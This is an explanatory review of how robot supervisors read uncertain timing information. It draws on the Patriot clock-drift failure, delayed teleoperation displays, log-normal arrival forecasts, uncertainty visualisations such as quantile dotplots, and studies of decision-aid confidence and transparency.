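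But the Army did not use the Israeli data to work out that limit. Officials assumed that other crews were not running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it defended fixed sites. The project office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later, it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and that a software change was on its way.

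The message described the fault correctly but gave no figure for "very long", so a crew could have read it as 20 hours or 20 days. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so crews who did this every few hours would have avoided any significant shift. The officials thought more detailed guidance was unnecessary because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

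Skeel found a gap in the simple explanation. To track a missile, the computer needs the time that elapsed between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error should cancel. Take two pulses one second apart, after 100 hours:

- If the software converts both times with the truncated value, it gets 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds, which is correct to about a millionth of a second.
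- If it converts the later time accurately and the earlier one with the truncated value, it gets 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds.

When programmers adapted the Patriot's software for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the software compared an accurate time with an inaccurate one, whereas two equally inaccurate times would have given nearly the right answer. Skeel also noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct range gate might not have saved the barracks.

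The same problem arises when someone combines reports from several machines. A commander who compares two robots' positions needs the robots' clocks to agree, and correcting only one clock can make the comparison worse.

### Driving a robot through a known delay

Some delays remain even when the clocks are accurate. A radio signal takes at least 2.56 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon and back, so a person manually driving a lunar robot from Earth sees the effect of each command at least that much later. Drivers typically move the robot a little, wait for the picture to show the result, and then move it again. Engineers have tried to help them since at least 1990 with predictive displays, which draw where the robot should be next.

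Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, asked what exactly such a display should show. They had 24 novices drive a simulated robot across lunar terrain with a constant round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds. Each participant drove once with the delayed video alone and once with each of three additions to it, in varying order:

- The network view had a timeline for each arrow key, along which a block moved until the command took effect in the video.
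- The path view drew the robot's expected wheel tracks on the ground, computed from the commands already sent. It assumed that the wheels would not slip.
- The envelope view surrounded the expected path with a cone that showed how far slipping, slopes and motor faults could push the robot off it. The cone marked a worst case under the simulation's own assumptions, without probabilities.

Participants had 300 seconds to reach a target. The researchers counted every pause of at least 2.56 seconds as a sign of moving and waiting. Afterwards, participants rated the mental demand from 0 to 20.

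| View | Average time | Failed runs (of 24) | Median number of pauses | Average mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 199 s | 2 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Network | 204 s | 4 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| Path | 138 s | 0 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Envelope | 185 s | 2 | 1 | 9.3 |

Participants were significantly faster with the path view than with any other view, and they paused less often than with the video alone or the network view. The envelope view made the task feel easier than the video alone did, but it did not reliably make people faster. Its median number of pauses appears as low as the path view's, but individual results varied so much that the difference from the video alone was not significant. The network view had no measurable benefit.

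Cardinaels and colleagues attribute these results to the driver's need to know where the robot will end up. The network view showed when a command would take effect, but drivers had to work out the position themselves, and several participants complained of the effort. One participant who used the envelope ended up watching mainly the middle of its far edge, in effect using it as a path.

The test may have been unfair to the network view, however, because the delay was constant. Once drivers had learned the delay, they gained little from watching it. On a real link, where the delay varies, the view's timelines would give drivers new information. The researchers kept the delay constant to separate its effects from those of fluctuation, and left variable delays to later work.

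The path view's advantage over the envelope also needs some caution. Cliffs and barriers kept the robot close to the route, and the study didn't measure accuracy separately from speed, so it can't show whether people who see a single line hit more rocks than people who see the margin around it. The scene was also static, so nothing in it moved while the image was being transmitted. With other vehicles around, the driver would still see their old positions, even if the robot's own motion were predicted perfectly.

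A commander who supervises a robot instead of driving it has more time, but her data may be minutes old rather than seconds. Predicting the robot's path then requires more assumptions, such as that it has not stopped or turned. Cardinaels and colleagues suggest that a display should keep checking its predicted path against new data, and shorten the path or fade its far end as confidence falls.

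## Predicted arrival and completion times

The commander most needs to know the chance that the robot will meet its deadline. That chance depends on how much journey times vary and whether they tend to run long or short, so predicting where the robot will go is not enough to estimate it.

### Why late journeys are later than early ones are early

A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s needs at least 8 minutes to travel a 720 m route. The trip has no maximum time, because a closed gate or a patch of mud can delay the robot for any length of time. Trip times therefore tend to cluster near the minimum and gradually become less common as they get longer, a pattern statisticians call a long right tail.

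Many causes of delay also multiply the duration. Mud that cuts a robot's speed by 20% makes any stretch of the route take 25% longer, whether that stretch would have taken one minute or ten. If many such factors combine, the logarithm of the duration is a sum of many parts and tends towards a bell curve, which means the duration itself tends towards a log-normal distribution.

In *Modeling Human Temporal Uncertainty in Human-Agent Teams*, Dominguez, La and Boerkoel tested how well the log-normal and three other distributions fit the time people take to do a task with a robot. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to play a packing game. Each player packed three boxes by dragging in items in a fixed order, taking some from nearby bins and waiting for a simulated robot to bring the rest. The log-normal fitted the times better than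 the normal, Weibull and gamma distributions on all three measures of fit, both for each box and for the whole game.

The best of four curves may still fit badly. The Anderson–Darling statistic increases with the distance between a curve and the data, and statisticians usually reject a curve when the statistic exceeds about 2.5. The log-normal scored 2.6 on the first box, 5.8 on the second and 13.6 on the third. The third box also had the longest wait for the robot, so many of the times probably clustered just above that wait. A log-normal curve starting at zero can't reproduce that cluster.

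These are human times, so they apply most directly when a robot waits for someone to load it or open a gate, but vehicle times show the same skew. Kay, Kola and colleagues modelled about two weeks of Seattle bus arrivals in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), and described a right tail as generally true of transit data. The log-normal is a reasonable first model for a robot's journey times, but engineers should check it against the robot's own records.

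### The chance of meeting the deadline

Suppose one robot's recorded durations fit a log-normal distribution with a median of 12 minutes and a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration) of 0.3. In the packing game, the spread was 0.62 for the first box, while players were still learning, and 0.30 and 0.26 for the next two. Multiplying the robot's median by *e*^0.3, or 1.35, gives 16.2 minutes at one standard deviation above the median, and dividing by it gives 8.9 minutes at one below. The robot is therefore as likely to be more than 4.2 minutes late as more than 3.1 minutes early.

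The chance that the journey time *T* is no longer than *t* minutes is

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/12) / 0.3),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. For the 15-minute deadline, ln(15/12)/0.3 is 0.744, and Φ(0.744) is about 0.77. The commander should expect this robot to miss the deadline nearly one time in four, although its label appears to leave three minutes to spare.

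The label is also ambiguous, because a skewed distribution has several typical values:

| Value | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely time | 12 × *e*^(−0.3²) | 11.0 |
| Median | given | 12.0 |
| Mean | 12 × *e*^(0.3²/2) | 12.6 |
| 90th percentile | 12 × *e*^(1.28 × 0.3) | 17.6 |

A designer could justify showing any of the first three as the predicted arrival time. If the display shows the most likely time, the robot will arrive later than predicted on 62% of its journeys, even if the model is perfect. If the commander wants a time by which the robot will arrive on nine journeys in ten, she needs the 90th percentile, which is more than five minutes later than the median.

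The same median can go with very different chances. With a spread of 0.1 the robot would meet the deadline 99% of the time, and with a spread of 0.62 only 64% of the time. All of these robots could truthfully carry the label "arrival in 12 minutes". (The chance that three robots all arrive in time is a separate calculation, and usually a lower figure.)

The deadline matters as much as the forecast. For the robot with a spread of 0.3, moving the deadline from 15 minutes to 18 raises the chance of success from 77% to 91%. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) gives a larger-scale example from a simulation of deliveries inside a hospital. In one scenario with two elevators and no robots, 55% of requests were late or incomplete with a 25-minute specimen deadline, and 38% with a 60-minute one. Adding robots under either of two dispatch rules changed the 25-minute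 figure by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers had to assume the deadlines because their data did not record how urgent each request was. A commander with an exact forecast but only a rough idea of her deadline is in a similar position.

The shape of the curve matters more when the supervisor is judging the chance of a long delay. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as this robot's journeys gives a 74% chance of arrival within 15 minutes, close to the log-normal's 77%. But for a journey of more than 24 minutes, the bell curve gives a chance of about 1 in 700, compared with 1 in 100 for the log-normal. If a robot that is 12 minutes late would endanger people, the bell curve understates the chance of that happening by a factor of about seven.

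Scheduling software seems to handle the wrong distribution shape somewhat better. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Control of PSTNs with Skewed Distributions*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, tested programs that decide when to start each task in plans with uncertain task durations. In a close study of one plan, when a program assumed a bell curve but the real durations were skewed, its success depended heavily on the exact shape of the skew. Yet giving it the right shape did not make it reliably better, and modifying the programs to account for skew gained little. Such a program can adjust its schedule as each task ends, while the commander has less room to adjust if she must decide now whether to send a replacement robot.

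### Recomputing the time that remains

Once the robot has left, the forecast on its label should cover only the journeys that are still possible. After 10 minutes, the commander knows that this is not one of the 27% of journeys that take less than 10 minutes. The simplest update, counting down from 12, would show "2 minutes" at that point without accounting for this information.

For a robot that has not arrived after *a* minutes, the chance that it arrives by minute *b* is

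P(*T* ≤ *b* | *T* > *a*) = [P(*T* ≤ *b*) − P(*T* ≤ *a*)] / [1 − P(*T* ≤ *a*)].

If the robot misses the 15-minute deadline, the chance that it arrives by minute 18 is (0.9117 − 0.7715) / (1 − 0.7715), or about 61%. The table lists results from the same formula for other times.

| Minutes since departure | Countdown from 12 | Median time still to go | Chance of arrival by minute 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
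| 0 | 12 min | 12.0 min | 77% |
| 10 | 2 min | 3.3 min | 69% |
| 12 | 0 min | 2.7 min | 54% |
| 14 | overdue | 2.3 min | 25% |
| 15 | overdue | 2.2 min | missed |
| 18 | overdue | 2.0 min | missed |

Between minutes 12 and 18, the median time remaining falls by only 0.7 minutes. A commander who repeatedly sees "about 2 minutes" may conclude that the software is broken, even though this is how the estimate should behave when the robot still hasn't arrived.

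The calculation so far assumes that every robot eventually arrives. Suppose instead that 50 journeys in 1,000 end in a breakdown and the other 950 follow the log-normal. At minute 15, about 217 of the 950 are still on their way, so 267 robots are missing, and 50 of them, or 19%, have broken down. About 133 will arrive by minute 18, so a missing robot has a 50% chance of arriving by then, compared with 61% if breakdowns are left out. By minute 25, about 7 working robots are still out, and the chance that a missing robot has broken down is 88%. Waiting two more minutes is reasonable at first but becomes a poor choice later, even though a forecast that leaves out breakdowns hardly changes.

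Elapsed time is also weaker evidence than a new position measurement. If a measurement at minute 10 puts the robot only halfway along the route, the robot will need about 10 more minutes at the same pace, and the 69% in the table no longer applies. The software should then recompute the forecast from the new position and the robot's actual speed so far. If it uses the planned speed instead, it will keep reporting the same number of minutes until arrival while the robot is stuck.

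Kay's group surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals, about their worst experiences with it. One complained that "My bus is perpetually 9 minutes away", and had watched other buses they could have taken go past while waiting. This passenger lost half an hour, more because the forecast gave no reason to change plans than because the bus was late.

### Six ways to draw an uncertain interval

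A display that shows more than one number must present them in a form that people read correctly. Some tasks have an uncertain start as well as an uncertain end, for example when a robot must wait for another to clear a narrow track before it can cross. In *Interactive Input and Visualization for Planning with Temporal Uncertainty*, Höhn, Wunderlich and colleagues (2023) write the relation as start + duration = end and point out that any of the three may be uncertain.

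Gschwandtner, Bögl and colleagues, in *Visual Encodings of Temporal Uncertainty*, compared six ways to draw such a task. All of them use a horizontal bar along a time axis for the period when the task is certainly under way, and differ in how they draw the uncertain stretch at each end:

| Drawing | Uncertain stretch |
|---|---|
| Gradient plot | The colour fades out |
| Violin plot | The bar's height follows the probability that the task is under way |
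| Accumulated probability plot | The bar's height follows the accumulated probability of the start and end times |
| Error bars | A thin line spans the stretch |
| Centred error bars | The bar ends at the most likely time, and a thin line extends to both sides of it |
| Ambiguation | The bar continues in a lighter shade |

The researchers tested 73 computer science students and analysed the results of 72. Each student worked with all six drawings. They first said whether they thought all times within an uncertain stretch were equally likely. They then read off the earliest and latest start and end times, and estimated the shortest, longest and average duration. With the first three drawings in the table, they also estimated the chance that the task had started or ended by a marked time. Finally, they rated how much they liked each drawing.

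Error bars and ambiguation worked well for reading the limits and durations. Centred error bars also had low error rates and were the most accurate for average duration, but they confused people. 47% took the times within the line to be equally likely, 36% did not, and 17% chose neither reading. Gradient plots produced the fewest errors in judging probabilities and did better than the violin and accumulated probability plots on start and end times, but the students liked them least of the six.

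The first task matters most for a commander. With ordinary error bars, 89% of the students assumed that all times within the line were equally likely. Suppose a display shows the middle 80% of the robot's journey times as a line from 8.2 to 17.6 minutes. A commander who reads the line as these students did will take 17.6 minutes as the latest possible arrival, although one journey in ten takes longer.

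When the researchers asked for the chance that a task had already ended, about one answer in ten seemed to give the chance that it was still going on. The researchers attributed this to their wording of the question, and correcting or removing these answers hardly changed the ranking. A commander who misread a display in the same way would take a 77% chance of arrival for a 23% chance.

The study used only bell curves, so it can't show how well any of the drawings conveys a long right tail. The students also looked at one task at a time and had nothing else to attend to.

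### Counting dots instead of judging areas

Kay and colleagues devised the quantile dotplot so that a passenger could quickly read a distribution on a phone, even a skewed one. The plot divides the distribution into equal shares of probability and stacks one dot for each share along a time axis. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance.

In a 20-dot plot for the commander's robot, the dots would run from 6.7 to 21.6 minutes. Five would fall after the 15-minute deadline, so she would read a 25% chance of a late arrival, when the true chance is 23%. In a 50-dot plot, 11 would fall after the deadline, and she would read 22%. If she will tolerate one late arrival in ten, she can count two dots in from the right of the 20-dot plot and plan for a time just before them.

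Kay's group tested the idea online with 541 people, 90% of whom already used OneBusAway. Each participant saw four displays: dotplots with 20 and 100 dots, a density plot (a smooth curve whose area shows probability), and a plot with 50 thin stripes. Participants answered questions such as how likely a bus was to arrive within 10 minutes. The researchers separated bias, a consistent error in one direction, from the scatter of the answers. They considered scatter the more serious problem, since people can learn to allow for a small, steady bias.

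When the true chance was 50%, the answers had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for 20 dots, 13 for 100 dots and for the density plot, and 16 for stripes. Participants slightly overestimated the chances with every display, possibly because of the right tail. The 20 dots had a real but small advantage over the density plot, a factor of about 1.15. This advantage disappeared with 100 dots, probably because people stopped counting and judged the area instead. People can recognise groups of up to about four dots without counting them, and few columns in the 20-dot plot are taller than that.

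Two design questions from the test also apply to robots. An early version showed the single predicted time at the edge of the screen, and people paid too little attention to the range beside it. The researchers moved the number onto the distribution so that people would see both. They also left out the age of the data, which experienced passengers had used to judge a prediction, reasoning that a good model would already widen the distribution for old data. That is sensible if the model knows the true age. But if a robot keeps resending its last position with a new timestamp, the distribution will stay narrow and the commander will have no sign that the position is old.

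### Whether better reading leads to better decisions

Reading a probability correctly is useful only if it leads to better decisions, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues paid people according to their decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Their analysis covers 408 participants, each of whom made up to 40 choices about when to go to a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for every minute in a museum and 17 for every minute at home after the ride, and lost 17 for every minute of waiting at the stop. Going later shortened the wait but risked missing the bus. After each choice, the computer drew an arrival time at random from the predicted distribution and showed the result. Participants received a base payment of $1.25 plus a bonus of roughly $1 to $2.40, depending on their coins.

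Each participant used one of ten displays. One showed only the predicted time. Three added a sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The others were an interval plot, a density plot, a density plot with an interval marked on it, dotplots with 20 and 50 dots, and a cumulative plot, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment.

The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, divided by the payoff of the best choice. This removes the effect of luck, so a participant who chose well but missed an unusually early bus still got a high score. They estimated that in the last trial, people with the 50-dot plot averaged 97% of the optimal payoff. That was 5 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 8) above the control group, which saw only the predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent,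 with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 lower than the control group's. People with the cumulative plot did nearly as well.

The sentences for 60% and 99% came close to the 20-dot plot, but the one for 85% did about as poorly as stating no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues don't conclude that 85% is a bad level in general. A sentence gives only one point on the distribution, and the best point to give depends on how bad it is to wait or to miss the bus in each case. With dots, participants can look up whichever probability they need.

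The 97% figure may be less impressive than it sounds. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) recommends comparing people's scores with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the general odds but never looks at the display. In its worked example, about salting roads before a frost, that decision-maker would earn $0.920 per decision, almost 98% of the $0.943 that an ideal reader of the forecast would earn. Without the same kind of baseline for the bus scores, it is unclear how much of the available information people used. The 5-point gain over the control group is more informative, but modest. Part of the advantage over the sentences may also come from the extra information in the dots rather than the way they present it.

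### From bus riders to robot supervisors

A commander has some advantages over a passenger. One is that she can be trained, and people seem to need training to use these displays. In the pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants unfamiliar with quantile dotplots found them fuzzier than density plots, but after an explanation, participants ranked them as more concrete. In the bus experiment, people also made better decisions with practice on most displays, over only 40 trials.

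But that practice came with immediate feedback on every choice, whereas a commander may see only a few journeys a day. She also can't count on the forecasts being well calibrated. In the bus experiment, the computer drew each arrival from the distribution it displayed, so the stated uncertainty was correct by construction.

The first few dots matter most to a passenger, who misses the bus if it comes earlier than expected, while a commander worries about the last few, in the long right tail, where the choice of model makes the most difference.

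The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of workload. Participants in the bus experiment had one decision to make and no other task. In the 2016 study, most participants who commented doubted that they could use the displays while walking to a stop. Some evidence from robots suggests that less detail can be better. Drivers of the simulated lunar robot were faster when they saw only a single predicted path than when they also saw a margin of error around it.

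Studies that test uncertain arrival times with people who supervise robots are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 hospital simulation compared dispatch rules and had no human participants. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) had human participants, but they used three interfaces to tell a robot how unsure they themselves were.

A commander's computer can have access to her deadline, an advantage the designers of the bus app could not assume. Kay's group considered telling passengers directly when to leave, but decided against it partly because the app would need so much information about each person's plans. A robot display could show "77% chance of arrival by minute 15" and update the figure with every new measurement. The commander would not have to do the counting, and unlike the sentences in the bus experiment, the display would give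 the probability for the time that matters to her. She would still need the full distribution if the deadline moved, or if being 10 minutes late was much worse than being one minute late.

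## How the display changes what supervisors read and do

Once the commander's computer has calculated a 77% chance of arrival by minute 15, a designer must decide how to present it, or whether to leave it off the screen. The form affects what she takes the forecast to mean and how much time she spends reading it. For the robot with a median journey of 12 minutes, the options include:

| Form | What reaches the commander |
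|---|---|
| No mark | "Arrival in 12 minutes" |
| Word | "Probably on time" |
| Percentage | "77% chance of arrival by minute 15" |
| Range | "80% chance of arrival between 8.2 and 17.6 minutes" |
| Graphic | A bar on a time axis from 8.2 to 17.6 minutes |
| Vibration | A pulse from a belt that gets stronger as the chance of lateness rises |

### How people misread each form

People who see a single number may still assume it has some error. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* reports three experiments with temperature forecasts. Participants who saw a single figure expected a wider range of outcomes than those who saw an upper and lower limit with a stated probability. They were also less decisive and worse at identifying unreliable forecasts. A commander who sees only "12 minutes" will probably allow for some error, but she has to guess how much, and she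 can't tell which of her three robots has the least reliable forecast.

A word is quick to read, but besides giving a rough probability, it draws attention to either the event happening or it not happening. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% could truthfully say that rain is "not certain" or that it has "at least a 50% chance", but the first phrase makes people think of a dry day and the second of a wet one. In three experiments with climate forecasts, "over 70%" and "under 90%" similarly led people's attention in opposite directions. "Probably on time" and "may be late" could both describe a 77% chance of arriving on time, but only "may be late" is likely to make the commander look at the robot.

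People don't always give consistent percentages, even though percentages seem to leave less room for interpretation. In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) asked people separately about the chances of different outcomes of one forecast, and the answers added up to more than 100%. Differences in numeracy and working memory explained only part of the errors. The practical harm may be small, since overestimating the chances was not consistently linked to worse decisions.

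Readers can mistake a range for two definite forecasts. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38°F and 44°F, drawn as a bar between the two temperatures. Some readers take 44°F as the day's high and 38°F as the night's low. Joslyn and Savelli, in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this a deterministic construal error, meaning that the reader doesn't realise the graphic shows uncertainty. Grounds and colleagues found that the error disappeared when they left out the graphic. Specialists can also make mistakes with ranges. One of Joslyn and Savelli's own figures defined the forecast as an 80% chance of a high that was at least 44°F and at most 38°F, which is impossible, and a *Corrigendum* (2022) corrected it.

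A commander of three robots could make the same mistake with a bar from 8.2 to 17.6 minutes, by reading the left end as when the first robot arrives and the right end as when the last one does. Even if she avoids that mistake, she could wrongly think all times within the bar are equally likely, as did most of the students who saw error bars in the study of task drawings.

The width of a range is also ambiguous. In five experiments on forecasts, some people treated a wide range as more likely to be right than a narrow one, while others treated it as a sign of greater uncertainty. Both can be correct. Widening one robot's range from 80% to 95% makes it more likely to contain the arrival time, but if two robots both have 80% ranges, the one with the wider range has the less certain forecast. A display should therefore use the same probability for every robot, so that a wider range always tells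 the commander that the forecast is less certain.

A supervisor's opinion of a forecast after the outcome is known may also depend on where the designer set the limits of the displayed range. Research on forecasts suggests that people judge a range mainly by whether the outcome fell inside it, and pay less attention to how far it was from the most likely value. If a robot takes 18 minutes, the same forecast will seem bad if the screen showed the 80% range, which excludes 18 minutes, and good if it showed the 95% range, from 6.7 to 21.6 minutes.

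Graphics can still work better than text. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web experiment with 230 pilots in which every graphic display of icing conditions led to better routing decisions than the existing text reports. The quantile dotplot also helped bus passengers. A graphic of a range needs particular care because readers can mistake its two ends for two forecasts.

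### Whether calibrated percentages change decisions

People can understand a percentage and still give it the wrong weight. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. One version of its weighting function is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

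where *p* is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, a value that researchers estimated for people in the United States, a stated 90% has the weight of about 79%, and a stated 5% the weight of about 11%. The commander would treat her 77% chance as if it were about 66%.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether correcting for this distortion would change what people do. They trained neural networks to predict rain in Australia and loan repayment. Each online participant saw 20 cases. In the rain task, 150 people rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their answer. After each case, they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

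Different groups saw the network's original probabilities, calibrated probabilities, or either of these adjusted to reverse the weighting function. A control group saw probabilities like the adjusted ones, but with outcomes the researchers drew at random.

Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between the predictions and participants' actions, which rose marginally in the rain task and fell slightly in the loan task. Probabilities that were both calibrated and adjusted produced the highest correlation in each task, although in the loan task their lead over the adjusted but uncalibrated probabilities was not statistically significant. Participants trusted the random version least, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly among the other versions.

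Calibration may have made so little difference because the original error was small. The original rain probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 9 percentage points on average, and calibration reduced this to less than 1 point. Few people would change their plans because a chance of rain went from 79% to 70%. Calibration might matter more for a robot that reports 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time.

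A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions, because someone who should rely on other evidence may do worse by following the prediction more closely. Loan participants gained or lost up to 10 cents per case depending on the outcome, but Nizri and colleagues compared the versions by correlation and trust, not by these earnings.

A drawback of the adjustment is that the numbers on the screen are no longer calibrated. For supervisors to give a 90% chance a weight of 90%, the display would have to show about 97%. The approximate formula that Nizri and colleagues used would show more than 99%. A commander who keeps records could rightly complain that one in ten of these near-certainties failed. If she used the figure in another calculation, such as the chance that all three robots arrive, that result would be exaggerated too. For trained supervisors, it seems safer to show the calibrated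 figure and teach them how to use it.

### Case-by-case confidence in icing

A supervisor who sees only an average reliability figure has to work out when the machine is likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the alternative of giving pilots that information, using a problem where a wrong response can be fatal. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but they require nearly opposite control inputs. The pilots had a neural-network aid for detecting and handling the icing.

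Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw the aid's confidence, a continually updated estimate of how well it could do its task in current conditions. A graph showed whether this confidence was high, variable or low.

Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group had been given the overall figure. Seeing confidence rise and fall seems to have given pilots a better idea of the aid's accuracy than a single number did.

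Such information can help or do harm. Suppose a pilot has to choose between two responses on each of 100 approaches, and the aid's advice is right on 75. It is right on 45 of the 50 approaches where the aid reports high confidence and on 30 of the 50 where it reports low confidence.

| What the pilot does | Correct responses in 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 45 + 30 = 75 |
| Follows high-confidence advice and always rejects low-confidence advice | 45 + 20 = 65 |
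| Follows high-confidence advice and otherwise decides from other evidence, correctly 70% of the time | 45 + 35 = 80 |

The pilot gains only if she has better evidence than the low-confidence advice. In the simulator, she could see whether the aircraft recovered, which may be why reversals were part of the benefit. But many pilots reported using the rule in the second row, always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, so they rejected some correct advice. Low confidence is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the opposite of the advice is more likely to be right.

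### Status displays and command displays

An aid can also present its conclusion as a description or an instruction. In an earlier icing experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond to it. The researchers varied whether the aid was right, whether the pilot knew the type of icing, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was on.

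Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and with unfamiliar icing. The researchers concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This may be because a pilot with a status display still has to decide what to do about the condition it reports. If the screen reports ice on the tail but the aircraft behaves as though the ice were on the wing, she may notice the conflict while she decides. A command lets her skip that step. With only nine pilots in each group, though, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

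The display could show the commander a status, such as "robot 2 has not moved for three minutes", or a command, such as "send a replacement for robot 2". If robot 2 has stopped because she told it to wait, she can more easily recognise from the status that sending a replacement would be a mistake.

### Showing reasons and predictions

A status message can still leave out why the machine is acting that way. In 2014, Jessie Chen and other researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model that sorts the information a machine gives its supervisor into three levels. They based it on situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next.

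| Level | What the display shows | Example for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | "Driving to the checkpoint by the valley track" |
| 2 | Reasons for the choice, including constraints | "The road is blocked, and the track should be firm" |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | "77% chance of arrival by minute 15" |

A level 2 display includes the level 1 information, and a level 3 display includes all three kinds. The commander who knows that it rained in the valley needs the level 2 information to find out that the forecast assumed firm ground.

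Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model with 45 students who monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with soldiers. The students were split into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw coloured zones where shelling, radio conditions or terrain could help or hinder the robot. The third saw all of this plus icons for the robot's expected state at the end of the route, and the opacity of each zone showed how certain it was. Participants answered questions about the robot during six scenarios and filled in a trust questionnaire before and after.

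| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Average workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | 38.1 |
| Status and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 | 37.2 |
| Status, reasons and predictions | 61.5 | 60.1 | 41.4 |

Trust rose only in the middle group. The pattern of change across the three groups was just statistically significant, but comparisons between pairs of groups were not. There was also no significant pattern in the scores from a different questionnaire about trust in robots, and no significant difference in workload. On the questions that all groups had the information to answer, average scores were nearly equal, at 78%, 78% and 76%.

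In the group with the fullest display, 12 people named the current status icons as useful and three named the zones, but nobody named the predicted status or the uncertainty marks. This may be the most telling result, because those people had the most information about the future but largely relied on what the simplest display offered. Boyce and colleagues consider the experiment closer to a pilot study because the groups were so small.

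*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*, a short conference paper by the same team, gives a more favourable account, reporting that people with more transparency information trusted the robot more. It concludes that such displays are effective for appropriate trust. The fuller report doesn't support a steady rise in trust with each level of transparency. Higher trust is also appropriate only if the robot deserves it, and the experiment cannot establish that because it varied the display but not the robot's reliability.

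### When reasons help more than confidence

A larger experiment varied both the reasons on the display and the machine's stated confidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to consider travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain on the route. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle.

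For half the missions, the display showed only how the software weighed the three criteria. For the other half, it also showed how the software had made its calculation, including which conditions it had taken into account and how they should affect each vehicle. On every mission, 67 of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

The fuller explanation improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. The confidence labels had no overall effect on any of these, although participants did use them. When the label was "somewhat", participants took longer, reported a higher workload and rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice, so they were more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

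Such caution can lead a supervisor to reject more good recommendations than bad ones. At the overall accuracy in this experiment, 75 of every 100 recommendations are right and 25 are wrong. A supervisor who rejects an extra 20% of both the right and the wrong ones would avoid 5 bad choices and lose 15 good ones. The balance for low-confidence advice depends on how often that advice is right, but the supervisor always needs some way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

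The researchers had thought a low-confidence label might prompt people to study the explanation more closely, so that the two would work best together, but they found no such combined effect. Their result conflicts less directly with McGuirl and Sarter's than it may appear to, because the students saw one of two words, while the pilots saw a changing graph and could also watch how the aircraft responded. Other findings are mixed. Alarms with several grades of likelihood have helped people more than alarms that are only on or off. But when people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, seeing an aid's confidence did not help them use its advice better, whether it was shown as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

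In earlier experiments of the same kind, the fuller display helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, and in one study it made them worse at rejecting it. A detailed explanation can make a recommendation look well founded, and a busy supervisor may not check each step. In another experiment, where participants knew in advance how reliable the software was, explanations made them less likely to dismiss good advice from less reliable software but did not stop them accepting bad advice from more reliable software.

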